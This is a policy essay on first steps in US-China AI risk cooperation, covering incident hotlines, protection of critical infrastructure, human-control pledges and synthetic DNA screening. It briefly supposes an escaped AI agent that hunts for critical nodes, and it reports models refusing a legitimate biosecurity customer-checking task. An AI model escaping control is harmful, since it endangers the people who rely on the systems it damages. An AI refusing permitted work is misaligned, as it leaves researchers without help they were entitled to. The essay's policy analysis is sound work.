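The case for a hotline is that it costs almost nothing and gets officials used to talking before they have to. It needs a small staff and some secure equipment, and neither country has to give up any AI capability. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing should develop this habit of talking early. Even people who favour a tough policy towards China can accept a hotline. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who wants stricter export controls, thinks dialogue could help build confidence. He also thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

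The United States and China already have a leaders' hotline and a defence telephone link. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that they need another channel because the existing ones fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. For example, a general who picks up the defence telephone may know nothing about stolen model weights.

A working channel costs little money, but it makes silence more alarming. Suppose Beijing finds an American agent in the hospital's network and thinks there is a 30% chance Washington sent it deliberately. Beijing believes Washington would give early warning of 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, because warning the target would usually spoil an attack. If Washington warns Beijing before Beijing complains, Beijing's estimate that the attack was deliberate falls to about 3%. If no warning comes, it rises to about 50%.

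If American companies report so little that Washington could warn of only 10% of accidents, a warning lowers Beijing's estimate only to 18%, and silence leaves it almost unchanged at 31%. It is dangerous to open a channel that Beijing trusts before Washington can reliably learn about accidents, because Beijing would then read a company's silence as a sign of hostility. An explanation given only after Beijing complains is also worth much less than an early warning, since a guilty government would call the attack an accident too.

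Al-Sayed considers a channel modelled on the nuclear centres pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable, because the companies hold the information that governments would share. The American and Soviet governments owned the nuclear weapons they notified each other about, but private companies build and run frontier AI. Some recent intrusions became known only because companies reported them. She adds that a channel between governments could distract attention from the developers whose failures caused the incidents.

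Those who share this concern often prefer rules like the ones for disease outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, every country keeps an office that the World Health Organization can reach at any hour. When health officials learn of a suspicious outbreak, the country has 48 hours to assess it by asking four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
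- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country must notify the organisation within 24 hours. The organisation can also act on reports from doctors, journalists and others, and ask the government to confirm them. A similar rule for AI would let a victim such as Hugging Face or the Australian health department start the process, even if the developer had not noticed the incident or had not reported it.

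These rules have their own first-mover problem. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government that expects similar bans has a reason to look less closely or report later, and the regulations don't penalize it for doing so. AI also has no equivalent of the World Health Organization, and the Trump administration is unlikely to help create one.

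The two approaches are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest, because the disease rules also depend on offices that answer the telephone. The rules add a duty to pass information to those offices, which is the most obvious thing missing from the AI channel. Congress or the Chinese government could impose such a duty at home without waiting for each other or for an international body.

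Both measures do well on the first two of the five questions for a first step. A government that sends warnings before its rival does may embarrass one of its own companies and reveal a little about how it detects intrusions, but it makes retaliation against itself less likely. A government that requires companies to report incidents learns about dangers at home even if the rival government never responds.

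Checking compliance is harder. A test call shows whether someone is staffing the hotline, but a government that conceals an incident will often go undetected unless the victim traces the intrusion. An annual review like the one the American and Soviet navies held would help a little, because each side could bring a list of unexplained intrusions and ask which of them the other had known about.

Two governments can set up a hotline, but they can't deal with the danger alone. An escaped AI agent can enter computers in any country, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. Other governments could join later if the first two agreed on a definition of a serious incident that everyone could use. That definition may be the most valuable thing the channel could produce.

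Mishandling the first alert could also damage the channel, much as an early failure usually ended cooperation in the Beijing experiment with rising stakes. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested that the two governments start with the easier task of exchanging information about recent incidents, where a slow reply would do little harm.

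## Agreements to protect critical nodes

A hotline is useful after something has gone wrong, but governments can also try to keep the most important systems from failing. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. By Microsoft's estimate that was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations because so many large organisations used CrowdStrike's software.

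A **critical node** is a system on which so many others depend that its failure spreads widely. Power grids, payment systems and widely used software can all be critical nodes. Nuclear command is also one, even though few other systems connect to it, because an error there could start a war that destroys the rest.

### Why a few systems matter more than the rest

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two kinds of computer-generated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, links joined random pairs of nodes, so most nodes had roughly the same number of links. The second grew one node at a time, and new nodes tended to link to nodes that already had many links. This produced a scale-free network, in which a few nodes, called hubs, have very many links and most have only one or two.

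Albert and colleagues then removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. Removing 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random didn't change the average, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. The network broke into small fragments once they had removed about 18% of its nodes, starting with the best-connected. The more even network held together until they had removed about 28%, and it made little difference whether they chose nodes at random or started with the best-connected.

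Suppose 20 of the 10,000 nodes are hubs. An accident that disables 100 nodes at random has an 82% chance of missing every hub, but an attacker who chooses which 100 to disable can take out all 20.

The same thing happened on a map of the real Internet with 6,209 nodes, each a whole network under one operator. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the average path length, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. Removing the best-connected 3% or so, fewer than 200 operators, broke the map into pieces. A later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, reports a similar contrast in food webs, which fragment after losing about the best-connected 20% of their species but could lose around 95% at random.

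These results are a poor guide to which power station or data centre to protect. Albert and colleagues counted connections and ignored how much each one carries. When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines, which may then overload, so a failure in a minor part of the grid can cause a large blackout. In August 2003, power lines touching overgrown trees in Ohio, together with a control-room software fault, led to a blackout that affected about 50 million people. The Internet result also depends on how the network is mapped. The engineer John Doyle and colleagues argued in 2005 that the best-connected routers mostly sit at the edge of the Internet, where losing one cuts off local customers without splitting the network. Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset examined nearly 1,000 real networks in *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019) and found strong evidence of the scale-free pattern in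 only 4%.

The broader lesson still holds despite these objections, because it depends only on a few nodes mattering much more than the others and on someone looking for them. An AI agent that has escaped and is pursuing a goal may also look for them, so the failures it causes may resemble an attack more than an accident. Protecting them appeals to diplomats because a short list of systems could cover a large share of the danger.

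### Hardening and its spillovers

The owner of a critical node can harden it by making it more difficult to damage or quicker to repair. A power company that installs better locks and backup controls is safer even if no other company does the same, so it has little reason to wait for others.

The owner of a critical node may spend too little on protecting it. Suppose a power company faces a 10% chance each year of an attack that would cost the company $50 million and its customers $450 million. An upgrade for $10 million a year would halve that chance, saving the company an average of $2.5 million a year and its customers $22.5 million. The total savings of $25 million a year far exceed the cost of the upgrade, but the company would lose $7.5 million a year if it paid for the upgrade alone.

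In May 2021 criminals locked computers belonging to Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. They got in through an old account that needed only a password. The company shut the pipeline for about five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, while drivers queued for petrol across several states. The American government then made cybersecurity measures compulsory for major pipelines. It didn't need any other country's agreement to do this, and no pipeline company lost ground to a domestic competitor that ignored the rules.

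### Promises not to attack

A government can harden its own grid, but it can't make a rival stop planning to attack it. That requires a promise from the rival, which brings back the problem of each side waiting for the other to act first.

Suppose the ability to black out a rival's cities in a war is worth 5 to each of two governments, and being exposed to the same attack harms each of them by 20. If both give up the ability, each is 15 better off. But each would prefer to keep its own whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If an attack would also do damage worth 6 to the attacker, perhaps because the two countries share banks or rivers, the value of the ability falls to -1, and neither government would want to use it. Each then gives up almost nothing by promising not to attack, and the promise still gives the other side some reassurance.

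The governments also have to say what they are protecting. A precise list may help an enemy choose targets, while a vague one doesn't make clear what is off limits. A list can also suggest that attacks on anything else are acceptable. Critics made this objection in June 2021, when President Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 types of infrastructure that Russian hackers should not attack. The list revealed no secrets, since the US government had already published these sectors, which included energy and water. But they covered so much of the economy that almost any serious attack would have violated the request.

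On 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Pakistan feared that India would do the same to its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January, each government gives the other a list with the latitude and longitude of its sites.

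Exchanging the lists reveals little, because they are confidential and satellites can see most of the sites. Nobody checks the lists, and each country reportedly left out an enrichment plant in the first exchange, in 1992. A government that omits a site keeps it secret, but has little basis for complaint if its rival fails to avoid it without knowing it was there.

The two governments have exchanged lists every year since, including after their 1998 nuclear tests and their 1999 Kargil war. The 35th exchange was on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the fighting of May 2025. During that fighting, rumours spread that India had hit a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. India denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation leak in Pakistan.

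Neither country has attacked the other's nuclear sites, but that is weak evidence that the promise restrained them. Both had other reasons to hold back, since each could retaliate with nuclear weapons and fallout from a bombed reactor could drift back across the border. The record is stronger evidence that a narrow routine can survive a very bad relationship. The routine probably lasted because it was easy to continue and because stopping would have looked like a threat.

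### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

In July 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for the peacetime use of computers. Under one norm, a state should not breach its obligations under international law by using computers to intentionally damage another state's critical infrastructure, or by knowingly supporting others who do. Each country decides which of its infrastructure is critical. The UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms.

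The assembly did so on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. American prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence with that attack and with releasing NotPetya, a destructive program that spread in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian tax software. The White House put the worldwide damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion. Russia denied responsibility for both attacks. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting since 2014, so a peacetime norm may not have applied between them, but NotPetya also hit companies in many countries that were at peace with Russia. It even hit Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company. An attacker that damages a critical node may also damage itself, but that risk evidently did not deter this one.

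The norm covers damage but leaves unclear whether a state may prepare to cause it. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently to be able to disrupt those networks in a crisis. The hackers had been inside some of them for at least five years. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that Biden raised the attacks on civilian infrastructure with Xi in Lima that November. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) called the accusation irrational and said no evidence supported it. In October 2025 China accused American spies of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's official time.

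A norm that states break can still help victims and their allies by giving them an agreed basis for complaint. But governments gave up nothing to join this norm and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

Some scholars therefore looked for a narrower area where attackers and victims shared more interests. In 2017 Tim Maurer, Ariel Levite and George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposed that the G20 countries promise not to alter the data of financial institutions. If banks could no longer tell who owned what, the panic could spread to the attacker's own banks. The proposal left governments free to spy on bank records, a practice few would have agreed to give up.

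Governments seem to have shown some of this restraint already. According to *The New York Times*, American officials considered hacking Saddam Hussein's bank accounts before the 2003 invasion of Iraq but dropped the plan, partly because they feared wider financial damage. But the G20 has not adopted the proposal, and a shared interest in the banking system does little to restrain a country mostly shut out of it. American prosecutors blamed North Korean hackers for taking $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 with forged payment instructions.

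### Two statements on human control

At the Lima meeting, Biden and Xi agreed on the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments' accounts include this statement. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made it before.

Neither government had to change anything to make the promise, so it is weak evidence of what either would do if human control became a disadvantage. Neither can inspect the software in the other's command system. The statement also does not cover the machines that advise the human. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed American missiles approaching, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he and his superiors had believed the system and launched missiles in response, the decision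 would still have been under human control.

The promise from the November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen is broader and less certain. Bessent described it on American television the next day. In the sentence AsiaOne quotes, he gave two versions of it, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not act alone in "major military actions". Some warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. These guns might break the first rule, but probably not the second.

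China's accounts contain neither version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", a general remark that doesn't mention the military. The longer Chinese report by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, includes the same remark. It also reports that Trump wanted closer cooperation on superintelligence and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it doesn't mention military decisions either.

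The omission doesn't show that Bessent was wrong, since such summaries leave out a lot. China's English-language account of the Lima meeting also left out a line about developing military AI prudently that appeared in the American account. But both governments put the 2024 nuclear promise in writing, while the 2026 promise rests on one American official's description. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal limits on AI. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

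By late November neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He added that China's army wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its enemies. An army that insists on human approval may therefore fear being slower than one that doesn't, a disadvantage of moving first that the nuclear promise mostly avoids.

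### Early access for defenders

A company can also protect critical nodes by choosing who may use a new model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The company instead gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

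This approach uses the hubs. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries where nobody has access to the model. Giving a few dozen organisations a head start can therefore protect many millions of computers.

How much early access to a model helps protect critical nodes depends on the developer's lead over attackers. If defenders can repair 30% of the remaining flaws each month, attackers who get a comparable model after six months will find 12% of the original flaws still open, while those who get one after a month will find 70%. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days with an advanced model before its release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). At the assumed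 repair rate, defenders would fix at most 30% of the flaws in that time, even if officials passed on every flaw at once.

Repairs can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed and then target people who have not updated. Hospitals and power companies are often slow to update because they can't easily switch their machines off. And a private company decided which defenders mattered most. Herzog, Berke and colleagues observe in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026) that AI companies have often stopped short of restricting their own valuable models. They want a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts decide together which capabilities need limits.

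### Which of these is a good first step?

Hardening does best on the five questions. An owner loses only what it spends, benefits even if it acts alone, and doesn't need to check whether others comply. Hardening also makes a later promise less risky, because a government with a well-protected grid loses less if its rival has lied. But it does nothing to persuade the rival to join.

A government that promises not to attack critical nodes gives up an option it might want in a war, and gets nothing in return unless its rival promises too. It is hard to check whether a rival has kept its promise, because it is hard to tell who caused a blackout. American prosecutors needed almost five years to charge anyone over the 2015 blackout in Ukraine. Keeping the promise in peacetime also builds little trust, since even an uncooperative Chinese government would probably leave the American grid alone in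 a year of peace. The number of countries that must join depends on the node. India and Pakistan could protect their reactors from each other with an agreement between the two of them, but an agreement on financial data needs almost every country with skilled hackers.

Early access for defenders requires only one company to act, and outsiders can see whether the model is on general sale. The company gives up some sales while it waits, and the delay achieves less if a competitor releases an equally capable model to everyone, since that ends the defenders' head start. If several leading developers agreed to give defenders the same number of months, each could more easily wait longer.

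A country benefits from keeping humans in control of its nuclear weapons even if its rival automates, because a mistake by its own machines could bring retaliation. Washington and Beijing can't verify each other's promise to keep human control, and that promise doesn't bind Russia or the other nuclear powers. But it does give officials something specific to work on next. For example, they could agree that a person will check any AI system's warning of an attack against a separate source before it reaches a leader, or they could tell each other where in the chain of command a human has to approve an order.

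## Screening of synthetic DNA and biological design tools

Companies that make DNA to order are also critical to preventing misuse, because many ways of engineering a dangerous virus require something they sell. A biologist who needs a gene uploads its sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and the supplier builds the molecule and posts it. Vaccine developers and cancer researchers buy DNA this way every day. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, showing that someone could recreate a pathogen without a sample of it. Private efforts to prevent misuse began after that experiment, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

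### From the order to the refusal

**Synthesis screening** means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the people who place them, before anyone makes the material. Software compares each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Usually nothing matches, and the supplier fills the order without the customer noticing the check. A match proves little by itself, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless ones and vaccine research often requires DNA from dangerous pathogens.

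The supplier also checks the customer. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of checks. When a customer signs up, the supplier checks their name against watchlists and confirms their employer and research purpose. If the software later flags an order, staff search publications, patents and institutional records for evidence that the customer has a good reason to want that sequence. They may also ask to see a grant award or a biosafety approval.

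An expert then judges whether the match is real and whether the explanation is convincing. The supplier can fill the order, ask for more documents or refuse. If it refuses, it can also report the customer to the authorities, such as the FBI in the United States.

### What a careful supplier pays

Checking a customer takes time and costs more than comparing DNA sequences. For orders of more than 200 base pairs (the paired letters used to measure DNA length), Acelas and colleagues cite average costs of £0.10 for the sequence comparison and £0.95 for the customer check. For an order that the software has flagged, the comparison costs £0.53 and the customer check costs £73.

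A typical gene-length order costs the customer $70 to $210, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Screening therefore adds only 1% or 2% to the price of an average order, but reviewing a flagged order can cost about as much as the customer pays. The average cost of screening also depends on how many false alarms the software raises. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reported in 2024 that suppliers flag about 5% of orders. At £73 each, those reviews would add an average of £3.65 per order.

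Suppliers disagree about how costly screening is. *Screening State of Play* reports on interviews with members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen. Three suppliers with their own databases didn't think screening was too costly, but the other established members said the cost was noticeable. A few said the largest cost was the time people spent reviewing flagged sequences.

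AI may make the customer check much cheaper. Acelas and colleagues gave five language models and two human specialists 41 customer profiles, each with a simulated order for a dangerous sequence. The best model was right 90.2% of the time and cost $1.18 per customer, while the specialists were right 89.0% of the time and cost $14.04. A person still decided whether to fill the order. The sample was small, and the researcher who marked the answers knew which ones came from people.

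Writing as a DNA supplier in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack says that a supplier that screens orders may lose them to a competitor that doesn't. Suppose a supplier makes a profit of $14 on each of 100,000 orders a year, and screening costs $1.40 an order. If every customer stays, screening costs the supplier $140,000 a year. If 5% of orders go to a competitor that doesn't screen, the supplier loses another $63,000. A rule that bound every supplier would prevent only this $63,000 loss, which is the first-mover cost.

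A careless supplier has little fear of being identified. IFP points out that without good records, investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to the company that made it. Competition also makes screening harder to afford over time. *Safety by design* noted in 2023 that the price of DNA had fallen but the cost of screening it had not, so screening takes up a growing share of the price of each sale.

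The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's capacity to make gene-length DNA. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so.

### Is 80% enough?

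IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and argues that this would greatly reduce the risk even if the rest never joined. But ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that a single underregulated supplier can become a loophole that undermines everyone else's screening.

How much partial screening helps depends on whether a malicious buyer knows which suppliers screen. If 80% of suppliers screen orders, a buyer who picks one at random has an 80% chance of being screened. A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them and avoid screening, even if 99% of suppliers screen.

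Screening sometimes misses a dangerous order, and a refused buyer may try again. The table shows a malicious buyer's chance of getting the DNA if screening catches 90% of dangerous orders and half of all refusals lead the police to the buyer before another attempt.

| Suppliers that screen | Blind buyer who tries once | Blind buyer who keeps trying | Buyer who knows who doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|---|
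| 20% | 82% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% | 100% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% | 100% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% | 18% |

Much of the protection here comes from reports to the police. Without them, a blind buyer who kept trying would eventually succeed at any level of coverage.

In this example, raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the persistent blind buyer's chance by 5 percentage points, while raising it from 70% to 80% lowers it by 10. Similarly, in IFP's more detailed model, which includes people who give up before ordering, patchy screening achieves almost nothing and results improve quickly above 50% or 60%. IFP concedes that "nothing magical happens" at 80%. The model is unpublished but available on request, and its estimates of the chances of deterrence and arrest are partly guesswork, since nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

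IFP's main analogy is LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets the police track a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. If 2% of cars have transmitters, a thief who steals 100 cars has an 87% chance of taking at least one that does. But someone planning a biological attack may need only a few successful orders, so low coverage would threaten them much less.

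The claim about 80% therefore depends on secrecy. IFP advises governments not to publish lists of suppliers that screen, because such lists would also reveal which suppliers don't. It cites three studies that tested suppliers, all unpublished for the same reason. This secrecy means that a careful supplier can't use its caution to attract customers, and the public can't judge how well the system works. It would also be hard to keep a secret shared by hundreds of companies and their customers.

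If every supplier of synthetic DNA has to screen orders, a buyer gains much less from knowing which suppliers are lax. But a national rule has this effect only in that country's market, and anyone can see which countries have no rule.

### The American policy of November 2026

In 2024 the Biden administration told scientists with federal research grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers only had to say that they did. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace this framework within 90 days. While they worked on it, suppliers had to prepare for a stricter stage of the old framework, due on 13 October 2026. According to Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, the government still hadn't issued the promised guidance eleven days before that date.

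The White House issued the replacement, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the biosecurity staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, sets out its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must do four things:

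- Screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the single letters of DNA or RNA, using a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- Verify its customers.
- Report flagged orders.
- Keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. They must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. NIST will write the standards and test both screeners and suppliers, instead of relying on their assurances.

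A violation can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years without access to federal money. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to police their own purchasing. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Certification gives suppliers what Olson called a selective incentive, because only those that screen can sell to federally funded laboratories. This can also influence suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool under the earlier framework because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants.

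But the policy does not cover laboratories, companies or individuals without federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens falls outside federal funding. NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy also makes it harder to keep secret which suppliers screen, as IFP wants. Researchers can't follow the rule unless they can find out which suppliers have certificates, and other people can presumably find out too. An uncertified supplier might still screen, so outsiders couldn't be sure which suppliers don't, but they would know more than before.

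American biosecurity experts cautiously welcomed the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it would make misuse harder, but that some key terms were vague and the length threshold left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and a later president can withdraw the policy.

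### Laws for every buyer

Only Congress can extend the American rule to everyone. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026. It would direct the commerce secretary to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. It would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. ChinaTalk describes the bipartisan House counterpart, H.R. 10197, as narrower. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them because they lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

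On 3 June 2026, an open letter urged Congress to require screening and recordkeeping for synthetic DNA. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories. AI executives gave up little by signing, because DNA suppliers would do the screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that American DNA manufacturers also signed. Their signatures are better evidence that an industry wants a rule it would have to pay for.

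Even that support may be partly self-interested, since large suppliers can absorb compliance costs that would hurt small ones. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that such rules could entrench established companies. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, reply that free screening tools have made compliance much cheaper and that a uniform standard puts competitors on equal footing. But free software helps less with customer checks, which cost the most.

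The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024, and IFP reports that the government has since named mandatory screening as a priority. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would require screening, but it has stalled because of disputes over genetically modified organisms.

The European Commission went furthest in December 2025, when it proposed a Biotech Act that would bind every business making or selling synthetic DNA in the European Union. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the Act to pass in 2027. Because it would apply to all sales in the EU, foreign suppliers would have no advantage there. NTI wants an American law to cover sales to foreign customers as well. This would prevent more misuse, but American suppliers would have to question foreign buyers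 who could buy from a local competitor that doesn't screen.

### Why the target needs China

By IFP's count, about 33% of gene-length suppliers are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. If every supplier outside China screened but none in China did, 67% of suppliers would be screening. If all three governments required screening and all suppliers under their rules complied, the share would be 69%. To reach 80%, about a third of the suppliers elsewhere would also have to screen.

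Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that American screening rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would comply to keep their American customers. But suppliers that never sell to Americans would not have that incentive, and a malicious buyer could order from one of them.

China has no national screening rule, but two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the industry consortium and say they screen. The government could therefore start by requiring the country's other suppliers to screen as these two say they do.

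ChinaTalk argues that screening belongs on the agenda of the AI talks between Washington and Beijing. Neither government would have to slow its AI companies or give up a weapon it acknowledges having, and an engineered epidemic could reach both countries. Screening is also easier to verify than a limit on AI training, because a neutral body could place harmless test orders that should trigger a warning and see how suppliers respond. This would be a modest addition to the Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries have joined but which has no inspectors.

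Sharing information about suspicious customers would be harder. Mehta and Hopkins think rivalry between the two countries discourages it. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that suppliers also promise to keep their customers' sequences confidential, because a sequence can be a valuable trade secret. The two governments could begin with common standards and tests, which require no customer data. An international standard for making synthetic DNA already covers screening, so neither would have to adopt the other's law.

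### Controls on biological design tools

A **biological design tool** is an AI model trained on biological data that proposes or alters proteins, genomes or other biological sequences. Scientists used one, Evo 2, to design working viruses that infect bacteria, some different enough from known viruses to count as new species. Such a tool could also help someone design a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble anything in a DNA supplier's database.

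Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that some screening software had missed AI-altered sequences and was then repaired. IFP considers getting more companies to screen more urgent than further work on this problem, because better software doesn't help at companies that don't use it. Developers are also working on screening that predicts what a sequence would do, instead of only checking whether it resembles known dangerous sequences.

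The makers of biological design tools could also act earlier. According to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, only 3% of these tools had safety measures in 2025.

One control is to keep a biological design tool on its maker's servers and admit only people whose identity and purpose the maker has checked. Many makers are university groups, which would have to pay for the servers and staff, and would lose users to tools that anybody can download. The restriction prevents almost no misuse if an equally good open tool exists, but it delays wider access by about a year if the restricted tool is a year ahead of the best open one. As with an AI company's lead, this time is most useful if someone uses it to improve defences.

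Developers can also limit the training data. The developers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants, which made the model less useful for designing such viruses. This protection remains when people download the model, although further training may weaken it. It also makes the model less useful to scientists who study those viruses to make vaccines, and they may switch to a tool that excludes less data.

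AI agents need controls too, because an agent could run a design tool and order DNA for someone who understands neither step. An AI company can refuse certain biological tasks or require proof of the user's identity, whichever design tool the agent would use. IFP proposes a credential that researchers would earn once and show to both AI companies and DNA suppliers. Suppliers would still need to know which person was responsible for an agent's order.

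Refusals can also block useful work. Acelas and colleagues had to leave several models out of their study, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they often refused to help check customers, citing biosecurity. A company whose agents refuse too much will lose biologists to a competitor or to an open model. An agreement among the leading companies could reduce that loss, but it wouldn't bind anyone running an open model.

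Governments can use research funding to influence some makers of biological design tools, as they did with DNA buyers. A White House policy on high-risk biology calls for monitoring the dangers of AI (Nextgov, *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026), and the head of the National Institutes of Health says it will hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting risky work. But such a policy may not cover tools made without public money or in another country. DNA suppliers can check a sequence whatever tool produced it, so their screening becomes more valuable as open tools spread.

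### How much risk would remain?

Gronvall points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, and screening doesn't address those methods. IFP agrees that live pathogens need comparable protection, because anyone who already has one doesn't need to build it.

Practical skill is another barrier. Sentinel Bio helped fund a trial in which 153 people new to biology spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus, some with access to AI models from mid-2025. The models didn't substantially help people complete the full set of tasks, but those who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. A sceptic can conclude that few people could use dangerous DNA even if they bought it, though IFP expects newer models to change that.

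Supporters often cite a British study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which found that compulsory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. That figure depends on how likely an attack is and how many attacks screening would stop, and nobody knows either number. If the study overestimated the expected harm that screening prevents by a factor of more than 3.5, the costs would exceed the benefits. IFP says RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* reached a similarly favourable result. That study was not intended to recommend one policy, but it discloses that a gift from Sentinel Bio helped pay for the research. The small field would benefit from an estimate by someone unconnected to the campaign for screening.

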